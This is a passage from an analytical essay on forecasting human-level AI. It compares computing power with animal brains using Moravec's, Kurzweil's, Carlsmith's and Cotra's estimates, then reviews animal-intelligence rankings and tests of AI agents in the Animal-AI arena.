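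Growth in data communication had slowed before, too. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to more than 150,000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that 30 more years at that rate would have produced about 200 billion modems. Forecasters around 1970 expected growth to fall to 25% to 30% a year, and it apparently did.

### Traffic since 2000

Coffman and Odlyzko expected Internet traffic to keep doubling every year until about 2010. Some analysts in 2001 thought growth would fall to 50% a year by about 2005, and data traffic before the Internet had grown at around 30% a year. The same kind of arithmetic that disproved the 100-day claim can test these rates over a longer period. The next table extends each rate from December 2000 to December 2025 and divides the resulting traffic among 340 million Americans.

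| Yearly growth | Traffic per person per month in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2,000–3,500 terabytes |
| 50% | 1.5–2.6 terabytes |
| 30% | 0.04–0.07 terabytes |

Yearly doubling can't have lasted until 2025. If it had, every American would have been receiving at least six billion bits a second around the clock, enough to stream about 900 high-definition films at once.

More realistically, a person might watch three hours of high-definition video a day. At about 3 gigabytes an hour, that is 0.27 terabytes a month, which would require average growth of a little under 40% a year since 2000. The estimate is rough, and backbone traffic may have grown more slowly, because video companies keep copies of popular films close to viewers. Traffic was still doubling yearly at the start of the period, so an average below 40% implies that growth later fell below that average, and it probably remains below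 it today.

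## Ranking machines against animal brains by computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec provided the numbers for the animal scale by estimating how fast a computer would have to be to do the work of an animal's nervous system.

Moravec also made an early version of the argument about insects. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) concedes that it may seem rash to expect intelligent machines within a few decades when computers had "barely matched insect mentality in a half-century of development". Many veteran AI researchers expected to wait centuries. Moravec thought progress would be much faster, because computers were improving quickly and AI researchers had only recently begun to benefit from this.

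### From the retina to the brain

Moravec starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot vision programs that did similar work. A human retina sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. In Moravec's account, each fibre signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so the retina's work takes

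1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second.

That is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed). Moravec takes the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The last step assumes that brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. Moravec (2000) calls this a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The size ratio is also only a round number. He describes the retina as half a millimetre thick and less than a centimetre square, which implies that the brain is at least 30,000 times as large.

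Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess playing was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, he could have called an efficiency of one three-hundredth plausible instead.

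Another check uses memory. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each stores one byte, as Moravec guesses, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which is also about one megabyte for each MIPS.

### Animals in MIPS

Dividing 100 million MIPS among the brain's 100 billion neurons makes each neuron worth about 1,000 instructions a second. A housefly with 100,000 neurons is then worth 100 MIPS. The table combines figures from Moravec's two articles and adds the number of doublings between each animal and a human.

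| Animal | MIPS | Doublings below human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middling insect, tiniest fish | 10 | 23.3 |
| Housefly | 100 | 19.9 |
| Guppy | 1,000 | 16.6 |
| Lizard | 5,000 | 14.3 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 10.0 |
| Monkey | 5 million | 4.3 |
| Human | 100 million | 0 |

These numbers are rough. In the same essay that puts a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, Moravec gives a rat's brain only 50,000.

Moravec rates each animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. A computer at insect level could act like an insect if someone wrote the right program, but the insect could not imitate the computer. Similarly, a computer with 100 million MIPS could imitate a person, but a person calculating by hand manages less than a millionth of a MIPS.

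Moravec also compares the growth of the largest nervous systems with the growth of computer memory, pairing each neuron with one bit. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons about 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits of memory by 1955. Apes with 20 billion neurons appeared about 30 million years ago, and the best-equipped personal computers had tens of billions of bits in 2000. Computers had gained about as much each decade as animals had every hundred million years. Moravec admits that pairing bits with neurons is arbitrary, so the comparison shows the relative speed of growth but not which computer matches which animal.

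### Twenty doublings

According to Moravec, personal computers in 1999 matched insect nervous systems but fell short of a goldfish's brain. They were a million times too weak to do the work of a human brain, a gap of twenty doublings, as in the earlier hypothetical example. He wrote that the computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. The next table shows extrapolations from each rate.

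| Doubling time | Human level, from 100 MIPS in 1999 | Human level, from 500 MIPS in 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2019 | 2016 |
| 18 months | 2029 | 2024 |
| 2 years | 2039 | 2033 |

A millionfold gap implies a starting point of 100 MIPS, but Moravec wrote in 1998 that AI programs already had 500 MIPS available. Starting from 500 MIPS makes the dates three to six years earlier. Moravec's forecasts fit the first two rows. In 1998 he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and in 2000 he expected the gap to close in "two or three decades".

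Kurzweil drew a similar chart comparing the computing power that $1,000 buys with the brains of various animals. It put the match with an insect brain at 2001. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. These dates imply that the price of computing power halves about every ten months.

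The two men's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a hundred, but their dates for hardware that matches it are close because Kurzweil assumes faster doubling. He predicts human-level AI in 2029, six years after he expects the hardware.

### Other estimates of the brain

Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson and other readers questioned Moravec's article in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to compare neuron counts instead of volumes, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too low, but a smaller ratio would mean it was too high. A separate calculation, based on signals between groups of cells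 in the cortex, gave him 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one large one. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than other tissue.

The most thorough later estimate is from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. His preferred method counts the signals that arrive at synapses:

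10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, near the lower end of the range.

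Carlsmith gives less weight to the retina. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, explains that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and signaling that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed. Carlsmith also finds that the brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Together, these uncertainties make the retina method's estimates for the brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

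Such errors change the date as little as Kurzweil claims only if computing improves fast enough. Carlsmith's narrower range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, covers 13.3 doublings. Those doublings would take 13 years if computing power per dollar doubled every year, but 49 years if it doubled every 3.7 years, as it did for GPUs between 2015 and 2022.

### Present hardware and Moravec's threshold

Carlsmith's example of a fast chip in 2020 is the V100, a GPU that cost about $10,000 and could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If each FLOP counts as an instruction, the V100 reached Moravec's 100 million MIPS a decade before his deadline, but at ten times the $1,000 he had in mind. In 2020, $1,000 bought a tenth of the computing power of a human brain on his scale, or about twice that of a monkey brain.

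The price still had to halve 3.3 times. At the rates Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs, a halving every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years afterwards, that takes 7 to 12 years. This suggests that $1,000 buys between a third and three-quarters of Moravec's human level in late 2026, and will buy all of it between 2027 and 2032. That is very good for a forecast made in 1998 across more than 17 doublings, even if it turns out to be a few years early.

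Counting a FLOP as an instruction is generous to Moravec, though. His scale is for general-purpose computers, but the leading chips have become more specialised. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), an investor's extension of Kurzweil's chart, shows the lead passing from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to chips designed for neural networks. Deep Blue, an extreme case, was worth 3 million MIPS at chess but only 1,000 at anything else. AI chips are far more flexible, but not every program can use their full speed.

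Computers are further behind the brain in memory than in processing speed. Moravec estimates that the brain holds 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every connection in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each step instead.

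Computers are also constrained by how much information they can pass between their parts. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compared them with brains on this measure and estimated that matching the brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. Computers that are near human level on one measure can therefore be far below it on another.

### The missing bee

*Singularity missed* (Piekniewski, 2024) argues that no machine yet behaves like an insect, which is surprising if computers reached insect level around 2000. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, find a particular kind of flower, collect nectar and return to the hive, many times a day. Piekniewski compares this to a combat drone that could fly into enemy territory, choose a target, drop a grenade and fly home. He writes that the drones in Ukraine still relied on remote control in 2024.

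Piekniewski concludes that Kurzweil's chart is at least two decades off, so people shouldn't expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s. This assumes that machines will reach each animal's abilities in the order of the chart, with the same delay every time. But machines haven't gained abilities in that order. Deep Blue beat the best human chess player when most AI programs ran on computers with only about an insect's capacity. The lack of a machine that can do what a bee does is therefore good evidence that the chart's labels don't describe what machines can do, but weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

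The drone is also only one example, and an army may want a person to choose the target even if a machine could do it. Tests of what bees and machines can do, described in the next section, are better evidence.

One reply to Piekniewski is that the chart shows only capacity. Moravec's definition supports this, since it describes what a computer could do with the right program. But a chart that doesn't predict insect-like behaviour at insect level can't predict human-like behaviour at human level either. A forecaster can use it to estimate when the hardware will reach a given level, but needs a separate argument for the software.

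Moravec can't rely on this reply completely, because he also predicted behaviour. He expected the first "universal robots" by about 2010. They would have 5,000 MIPS of computing power and lizard-like minds, and people could program them for almost any simple chore. No such robots were on sale in 2010, although that much computing power was already cheap. He was right that small robot vacuum cleaners would come first.

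Moravec offers a partial excuse for the shortage of insect-like robots. Industrial customers wanted robots that could go six months without a serious mistake, and they rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot. Insects routinely take lethal risks, and a colony can survive the loss of many bees. A robot could therefore match an insect and still be useless in a factory. This explanation applies less well to the drones, since armies expect to lose some.

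Another reply is that software lags behind hardware. That is probably true, but the length of the lag matters. Kurzweil allows six years between human-level hardware and human-level AI, while the lag at insect level was already 23 years when Piekniewski wrote. The lag could be shorter at human level, because companies will pay much more for a machine that does human work than for an artificial bee, but Kurzweil's chart contains no evidence of how much shorter.

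### Whether computing power sets the pace

Moravec expected software to follow hardware fairly closely because he thought slow computers had been holding AI back. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved to cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and their programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year. Moravec matched the abilities of robot vision programs to the speed they required:

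| MIPS | What a vision program could do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Track a white line |
| 10 | Follow complex patches of grey |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find objects in clutter |

Hanson, an economist, asked whose computers were supposed to determine progress in AI. If it depended on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the fastest machine available to AI researchers, Moravec had to show that this machine had also been stuck at 1 MIPS. Hanson added that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields seemed to need fast computers. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was programs' lack of knowledge, and he saw no particular reason to expect progress on those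 problems to follow computer speed.

Moravec answered that AI laboratories had never been able to afford real supercomputers. Some had received a cheaper alternative, the Connection Machine, with 4,096 small processors. When he tried to run his robot program on one in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop computer.

He also worked through Hanson's suggestion with a simple model in which human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, an ordinary workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. In the model, firing some researchers pays for faster computers for the rest.

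| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year when hardware is sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | 14 |

Firing 99% of the researchers would gain only six years, because prices fall so quickly anyway. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, which depend on trial and error and some luck.

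This is a partial concession to Hanson, because it makes progress depend on the number of researchers and experiments as well as on computer speed. Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but maintained that computing power was the main one at the time. Hanson replied that the model still lacked an estimate of how many trials AI would take and how researchers and computers together produce them. He noted that unless hiring everyone at once had some disadvantage, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

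Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, said speed was just one necessary condition. He recalled that an earlier AI project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines could make per second, but had achieved little. Moravec answered that scale matters a great deal. He argued that a mouse can't reach human intelligence with a brain a thousandth the size of a human's, and that the computers AI researchers had used were much further behind than that.

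### Biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level program. Developers also have to train a modern AI system, which takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended the comparison with brains to training. As *Biological Anchors* explains, the foundation had asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her method, published in 2020, has the following steps:

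1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system with human abilities. Cotra made several such estimates, the "biological anchors". The main ones start from the computing power of the human brain and vary the length of the tasks the system must learn to plan, from seconds to years.
2. Estimate how fast effective compute is growing, from trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms.
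3. Find the date when developers will have enough effective compute for training, and average the results across the anchors.

The forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities generally, centred on the 2050s. In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander considers this about twenty years too late. His numbers come from a 2025 review in which John Crox checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against data from the research organisation Epoch.

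| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The first forecast figure follows from the other two. Over five years, the forecast rates multiply effective compute by about 600 and the measured rates by about 140,000. If AGI requires a trillion times more effective compute, as Alexander suggests, reaching it would take 22 years at the forecast rates and 12 at the measured rates.

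The measured rates are also relevant to Hanson's exchange with Moravec. On a logarithmic scale, a little over half of the growth in effective compute came from using more computation, and the rest from better algorithms. Computing power has been the larger factor, as Moravec expected, but a forecast based on it alone would have missed nearly half of the growth.

Cotra predicted spending and hardware prices well. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of her error in effective compute, again on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown, her main source, had measured how much less computation newer networks needed to match an image-recognition system from 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research found that efficiency improves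 much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become easy. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was mostly sound and that one bad parameter ruined the forecast. But he is comparing 2030 with what forecasters believed in 2026, and agreement with other forecasts doesn't show that the date is right.

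*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to his essay, rejects the method itself. It criticizes in particular the anchor that counted all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, more than 90% of which came from nematode worms. The amount of computation in worms has no obvious connection to the cost of training an AI system. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the forecast. The reply answers that there is little reason to trust the other anchors if the same process produced this one.

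The same reply argues that AI sped up partly because developers let models do more computation while answering a question, a factor Cotra's model left out. It credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the better forecast. He expected AGI earlier than Cotra did because he thought researchers would look for a new approach if the current one was going to take until the 2050s. Alexander agrees about the earlier date, but has so far seen no new approach large enough to fit Yudkowsky's argument.

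The step from brains to machines is also weak. Cotra assumed that AI systems in 2020 needed roughly 300 times as much computation as a brain to do the same work. David Schneider-Joseph points out, in a comment Alexander passes on in *Open Thread 422*, that this figure came largely from comparing other human inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given about the same number twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of AI.

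Researchers could check Cotra's growth rates within five years, but nobody can yet check her estimates of how much computation AGI requires. Errors in those estimates matter less when growth is faster. If AGI needs a thousand times more training computation than she thought, reaching that level would take more than five extra years at the growth rate she expected and about three at the measured rate, provided that effective compute keeps growing that fast.

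## Ranking AI systems against animals by behaviour

Moravec ranked animals by the computing power of their nervous systems, but machines don't behave like the animals they match on his scale. The alternative is to rank animals by what they can do and place a machine among them by giving it the same tests. This works only if animals can be ranked by ability, and psychologists have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether they can.

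### The ladder of living species

Aristotle arranged living things on a ladder from lower to higher, and some psychologists still used one in the 1960s. M. E. Bitterman, who compared learning in fish, turtles, pigeons and rats, wrote about what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that living species don't form such a scale.

Dewey (2007) explains their reasoning in a psychology textbook. Cats did not descend from rats, nor monkeys from cats. Each species has evolved separately for millions of years and thinks in its own way, so there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression. Listing rat, cat, monkey and human in order wrongly suggests that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat.

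In Bitterman's own experiments, turtles behaved like fish on visual problems but more like rats on spatial ones, so their rank depended on the type of problem.

However, a ranking doesn't need a line of descent. People can rank living animals by weight or running speed even though none descended from the others. The psychologist Gary Greenberg defends a modified ladder, in which greater complexity indicates evolutionary progress.

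Hodos and Campbell's objection weakens the forecast more than it weakens the ranking. Someone who says that AI is at insect level and will reach mouse level next assumes that machines pass through the levels in order. Even if mice rank above insects on some measure, a machine that gets better at what insects do won't necessarily start to behave like a mouse.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued in *Vertebrate Intelligence* that experimenters had not shown any non-human vertebrate species to be more intelligent than another. When one species did better on a test, it might have seen the objects more clearly or wanted the food more. Macphail therefore proposed to assume, until someone proved otherwise, that there were "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" other than humans (quoted in *The Comparative Psychology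 of Intelligence*, 2021). All animals have to detect what causes what, and he thought they mostly did so by forming associations. He attributed humans' superior intelligence to language.

Moravec's table gives a guppy 1,000 MIPS and a monkey 5 million, a gap of more than twelve doublings. If Macphail is right, general intelligence stays the same across that gap and then rises sharply in the last four doublings before humans. A forecaster who watched machines pass the guppy, the lizard and the mouse would then learn nothing about how close the machines were to human ability. Language would be much more informative, and AI systems learned to use it long before they could do many of the things animals do.

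Few researchers now accept the whole claim. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) presents evidence from birds that species differ in intelligence and that some of their behaviour goes beyond association. In studies of number, some vertebrates never learned to judge absolute quantities flexibly, and those that did varied in accuracy. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) supports Macphail's view that vertebrates don't differ in kind, but argues that they differ in degree.

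Macphail's argument also has a logical weakness, because an experiment that fails to find a difference may have been too small or too crude to detect one. But his warning about perception and motivation still applies to every test of animals, and to machines too.

### General factors within and across species

A single scale would be easier to defend if animals that did well on one test also did well on others, as they do within many species. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively and explained this with a general factor, *g*. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, *g* accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores, and similar factors account for 30% to 60% in other animals. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* gives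 38% to 43% for mice tested on five learning tasks.

These percentages sound more impressive than they are. Suppose that an experimenter gives p tests and that every pair of them has the same correlation r. In the simplest calculation, the strongest factor then accounts for the share

(1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p

of the variation. If that share is 40% on five tests, r is 0.25. A mouse's score on one task then predicts r², or about 6%, of the variation in its score on another. Five completely unrelated tests would still give a share of 20%.

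The share also depends on the number of tests. With the same correlation of 0.25, twenty tests would give 29%, so percentages from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

Not every study finds a single general factor. In song sparrows, researchers found two, possibly because the birds' scores varied too much from year to year. Even a clear general factor may only reflect how quickly an animal learns associations, since tests that look different can all depend on this. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that the usual statistical methods can mislead when misapplied.

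A general factor within a species describes how individuals of that species differ from one another. It doesn't show how the species ranks against others, or even whether a mouse and a pigeon belong on the same scale. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, have concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability at all.

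Comparisons between species give mixed results, but some primates rank consistently above others on three abilities. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* cites a survey which found that primates that invent more new behaviours also use more tools and learn more from one another. Chimpanzees and their close relatives, together with orangutans and capuchin monkeys, account for 96% of the recorded cases of tool use. Even when corrected for how much researchers study them, their rates are two to five standard deviations above the primate average.

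Other tests do not support a single ranking. *A Modular Mind?* analysed the scores of individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found that performance depended partly on the species and partly on the type of task.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes an earlier experiment with chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems with physical objects, but the children did far better on social ones. Whether a chimpanzee is at the level of a small child therefore depends on the test. Ravens also fit Moravec's scale poorly, because they matched apes whose brains are many times larger.

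Even the most favourable of these results only ranks species by intelligence. Standard deviations show how unusual a species is among primates, but not whether an orangutan is twice or ten times as intelligent as a lemur. A forecaster can't count doublings of intelligence without such ratios.

### One dimension for AI systems

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by testing many models, just as they test many mice. David Ilić reported in 2023 that one factor explained 85% of the variation among more than a thousand language models on a public leaderboard. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

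Language models' scores are likely to move together. Developers train most models in similar ways on similar text, so a larger model tends to be better at almost everything in the test. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g*, the common factor in the scores, describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. Adding a chess computer and a robot vacuum cleaner to the sample would weaken the common factor without changing any of the language models.

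Language models also improve faster at some tasks than at others. *CogGym* (2026) tested 50 of them on 258 psychology experiments about everyday reasoning, taken from 100 papers. Larger and more recent models gave answers closer to people's, but this improvement was considerably slower than on tests of mathematics and coding. A forecaster would need at least two growth rates for the same models, one for everyday reasoning and one for mathematics and coding.

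The next table gives the share of the variation in people's answers that the best models could predict. The last column shows how well answers from half of the participants predicted answers from the other half.

| Type of experiment | Best model | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 59% | 93% |
| Images | 58% | 95% |
| Video | 43% | 92% |

This scoring measures similarity to people, so a model loses marks for answering correctly where most people go wrong. The models may therefore reason somewhat better than the table suggests. But answering questions about a video is very different from an animal finding food behind a wall. A common factor in such scores doesn't include animal abilities unless the tests measure them.

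### The Animal-AI Olympics

In 2019 Crosby, Beyret, Shanahan and colleagues organised the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which computer programs had to solve problems adapted from experiments on animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which introduced the software, explains that AI researchers often test a program on tasks almost identical to the ones it trained on. Animal psychologists have methods for testing a particular skill and adapting the test to each species.

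Each program, or agent, controls a ball in a simulated square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. It earns points by touching green or yellow balls, which stand for food, and fails if it touches a red ball or a red patch of floor. It also loses points as time passes.

The 300 tasks, each in three versions, are arranged in ten levels. The first level has food in an open arena. Later levels test object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) and tool use. In one task, the agent can push either of two blocks, but pushing one of them would knock the food into the danger zone.

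More than 60 agents entered. Their developers could practise with the arena and its objects but didn't see the tasks. Most agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The developers of the winning agent, called Trrrrr, had also rewarded it for moving upwards, so it looked for ramps.

### Children and agents in the same arena

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues turned 40 of these tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children. They compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the agents. Neither group included participants who had failed at least half of the easiest tasks or had not completed all 40.

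On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on finding food in the open or on simple choices between rewards. The children did significantly better on each of the other eight levels, although both groups struggled with tools. Each of the 40 tasks was solved by at least six children, so none was impossible.

The agents' performance on one simple navigation task differed sharply from their performance on a similar task in which the walls, floor and ceiling had ordinary colours. Colour should make no difference to a player who understands the task, so the agents had probably learned shortcuts that worked only in familiar surroundings.

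The children had twice as long for each task, because people react more slowly than programs, and they brought years of experience with real objects. These advantages matter when judging how well the agents learn, but less when judging what they can do.

No animals took part, which is the main limitation for ranking these agents against animals. The tasks came from experiments with real animals, but a crow that solves a puzzle with sticks and tubes has not solved the on-screen version. The agents performed worse than children aged six to ten, but the results don't show whether their abilities were closer to those of a goldfish or a chimpanzee.

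### Later agents

In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues released an improved version of the arena and tested more agents on all 900 versions of the tasks. Two of the new agents were learning programs: Dreamer-v3, then among the most advanced, and PPO, a standard method. Unlike the 2019 competitors, both trained on tasks from the test. The table shows where each agent would have placed in the competition.

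| Agent | Training | Place out of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trrrrr | 70 million steps, without the test tasks | 1st |
| ironbar | 20 million steps, without the test tasks | 2nd |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 million steps on test tasks | 25th |
| Hand-written rules | None | 27th |
| Random actions | None | 60th |
| PPO | 25 million steps on test tasks | 61st |

Trrrrr and ironbar also used versions of PPO, which their developers had adapted and trained on exercises of their own design. The same basic method therefore produced both the winning entry and another team's entry that did worse than random actions. Because scores in this test reflect the developers' skill and effort as well as the method, it is hard to extend a trend from one year's scores to the next.

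The hand-written rules did nearly as well as Dreamer-v3, which had 200 million adjustable parameters. The agent following them mostly headed for any food its sensors detected and moved aside when it got stuck. It had easier information, since its sensors identified each object and its distance, while Dreamer-v3 had to interpret a picture. But an insect could plausibly follow rules like these, and they did better than more than half of the competitors.

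A ball-shaped agent also doesn't have to do much of what animals find difficult, such as coordinating their legs. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a similar environment in which the agent has limbs.

### Language models in the arena

Language models can control the ball by writing commands, although they don't train by moving around. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tasks the children had played. After each set of commands, the model received a picture of the new view from the ball. It could then describe the scene, plan, turn the ball by a chosen angle or move it a chosen distance. Each model tried every task three times.

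The models completed some tasks on the two easiest levels and very few on the harder ones. None did better than the ten best competition agents on any level, and the children were clearly ahead overall. In a second experiment on the first three levels, Mecattaf and colleagues added a worked example with pictures, roughly equivalent to the instruction video the children had watched, but it made no notable difference overall.

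Some of these failures came from the controls. A model that turned the ball 180 degrees saw nothing during the turn, so it could miss food directly to its right. The models often steered almost correctly but narrowly missed the food and had to turn back. They could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, while the children and the competition agents could adjust their movements at every moment. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have hidden what the models understood.

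Developers have since released far more capable models, so these scores are out of date. The models tested had an unusual combination of abilities. In 2024 they could write working programs and answer university-level questions, but they had trouble getting a ball around a wall.

### Bees and image classifiers

One comparison did use results from real animals. Eleni, who was studying AI timelines as an intern with Open Philanthropy, compared how well bees and image-classification programs learn new categories from only a few examples. Their accuracy was broadly similar, but the programs used roughly 1,000 times less computation than she estimated for a bee's brain.

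Cotra's forecast, described in the previous section, depends on this kind of ratio between brain and machine computation. If the ratio for bees also held for people, a machine would need only about 10¹² FLOP/s to match a human brain, rather than the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith considered probably sufficient. Cotra had instead assumed that AI systems needed more computation than a brain. Even so, the bee comparison moved Eleni only slightly towards an earlier date than Cotra's.

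That caution was reasonable. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the program only classifies images, while a bee's brain also detects movement, judges depth and does much else. A specialised program should need less computation than an all-purpose brain. He added that bees are probably more flexible than the program even at classification. Eleni agreed, because bees can learn to recognise abstract shapes and might also cope with stylised images.

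The best programs of the time reached about 90% accuracy on images of comparable sharpness, so better performance was clearly possible. This addresses another reader's suspicion that the images were too blurred for anyone to classify well, in which case similar scores would mean little.

Piekniewski complained that no machine behaves like a bee. Programs had matched bees at one visual task with far less computation, but nobody had built a drone that could forage like a bee. These facts are consistent, and neither establishes whether machines as a whole have reached "bee level".

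### LeCun's cat

In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal that the most advanced AI systems were less intelligent than a house cat. He argued that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan. He thought language models had none of these and seemed intelligent only because they handled words well.

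The experiments in the Animal-AI arena fit his view of physical understanding in 2024, though they compared the models with children, not cats. His view of reasoning fits the evidence less well now, because language models solve research problems in mathematics, which takes long chains of correct steps. Someone could still argue that they reason differently from people or cats, but it is hard to claim that they can't reason at all.

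LeCun's comparison is most useful as a list of missing abilities that people can test one by one, since a machine's ability to prove a theorem is no evidence that it could jump onto a shelf without knocking over a vase. An overall ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. A cat still ranks above a language model if physical skill counts for most of intelligence, but far below it if mathematics does, and LeCun gives no rule for choosing the weights.

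### From mouse to Einstein

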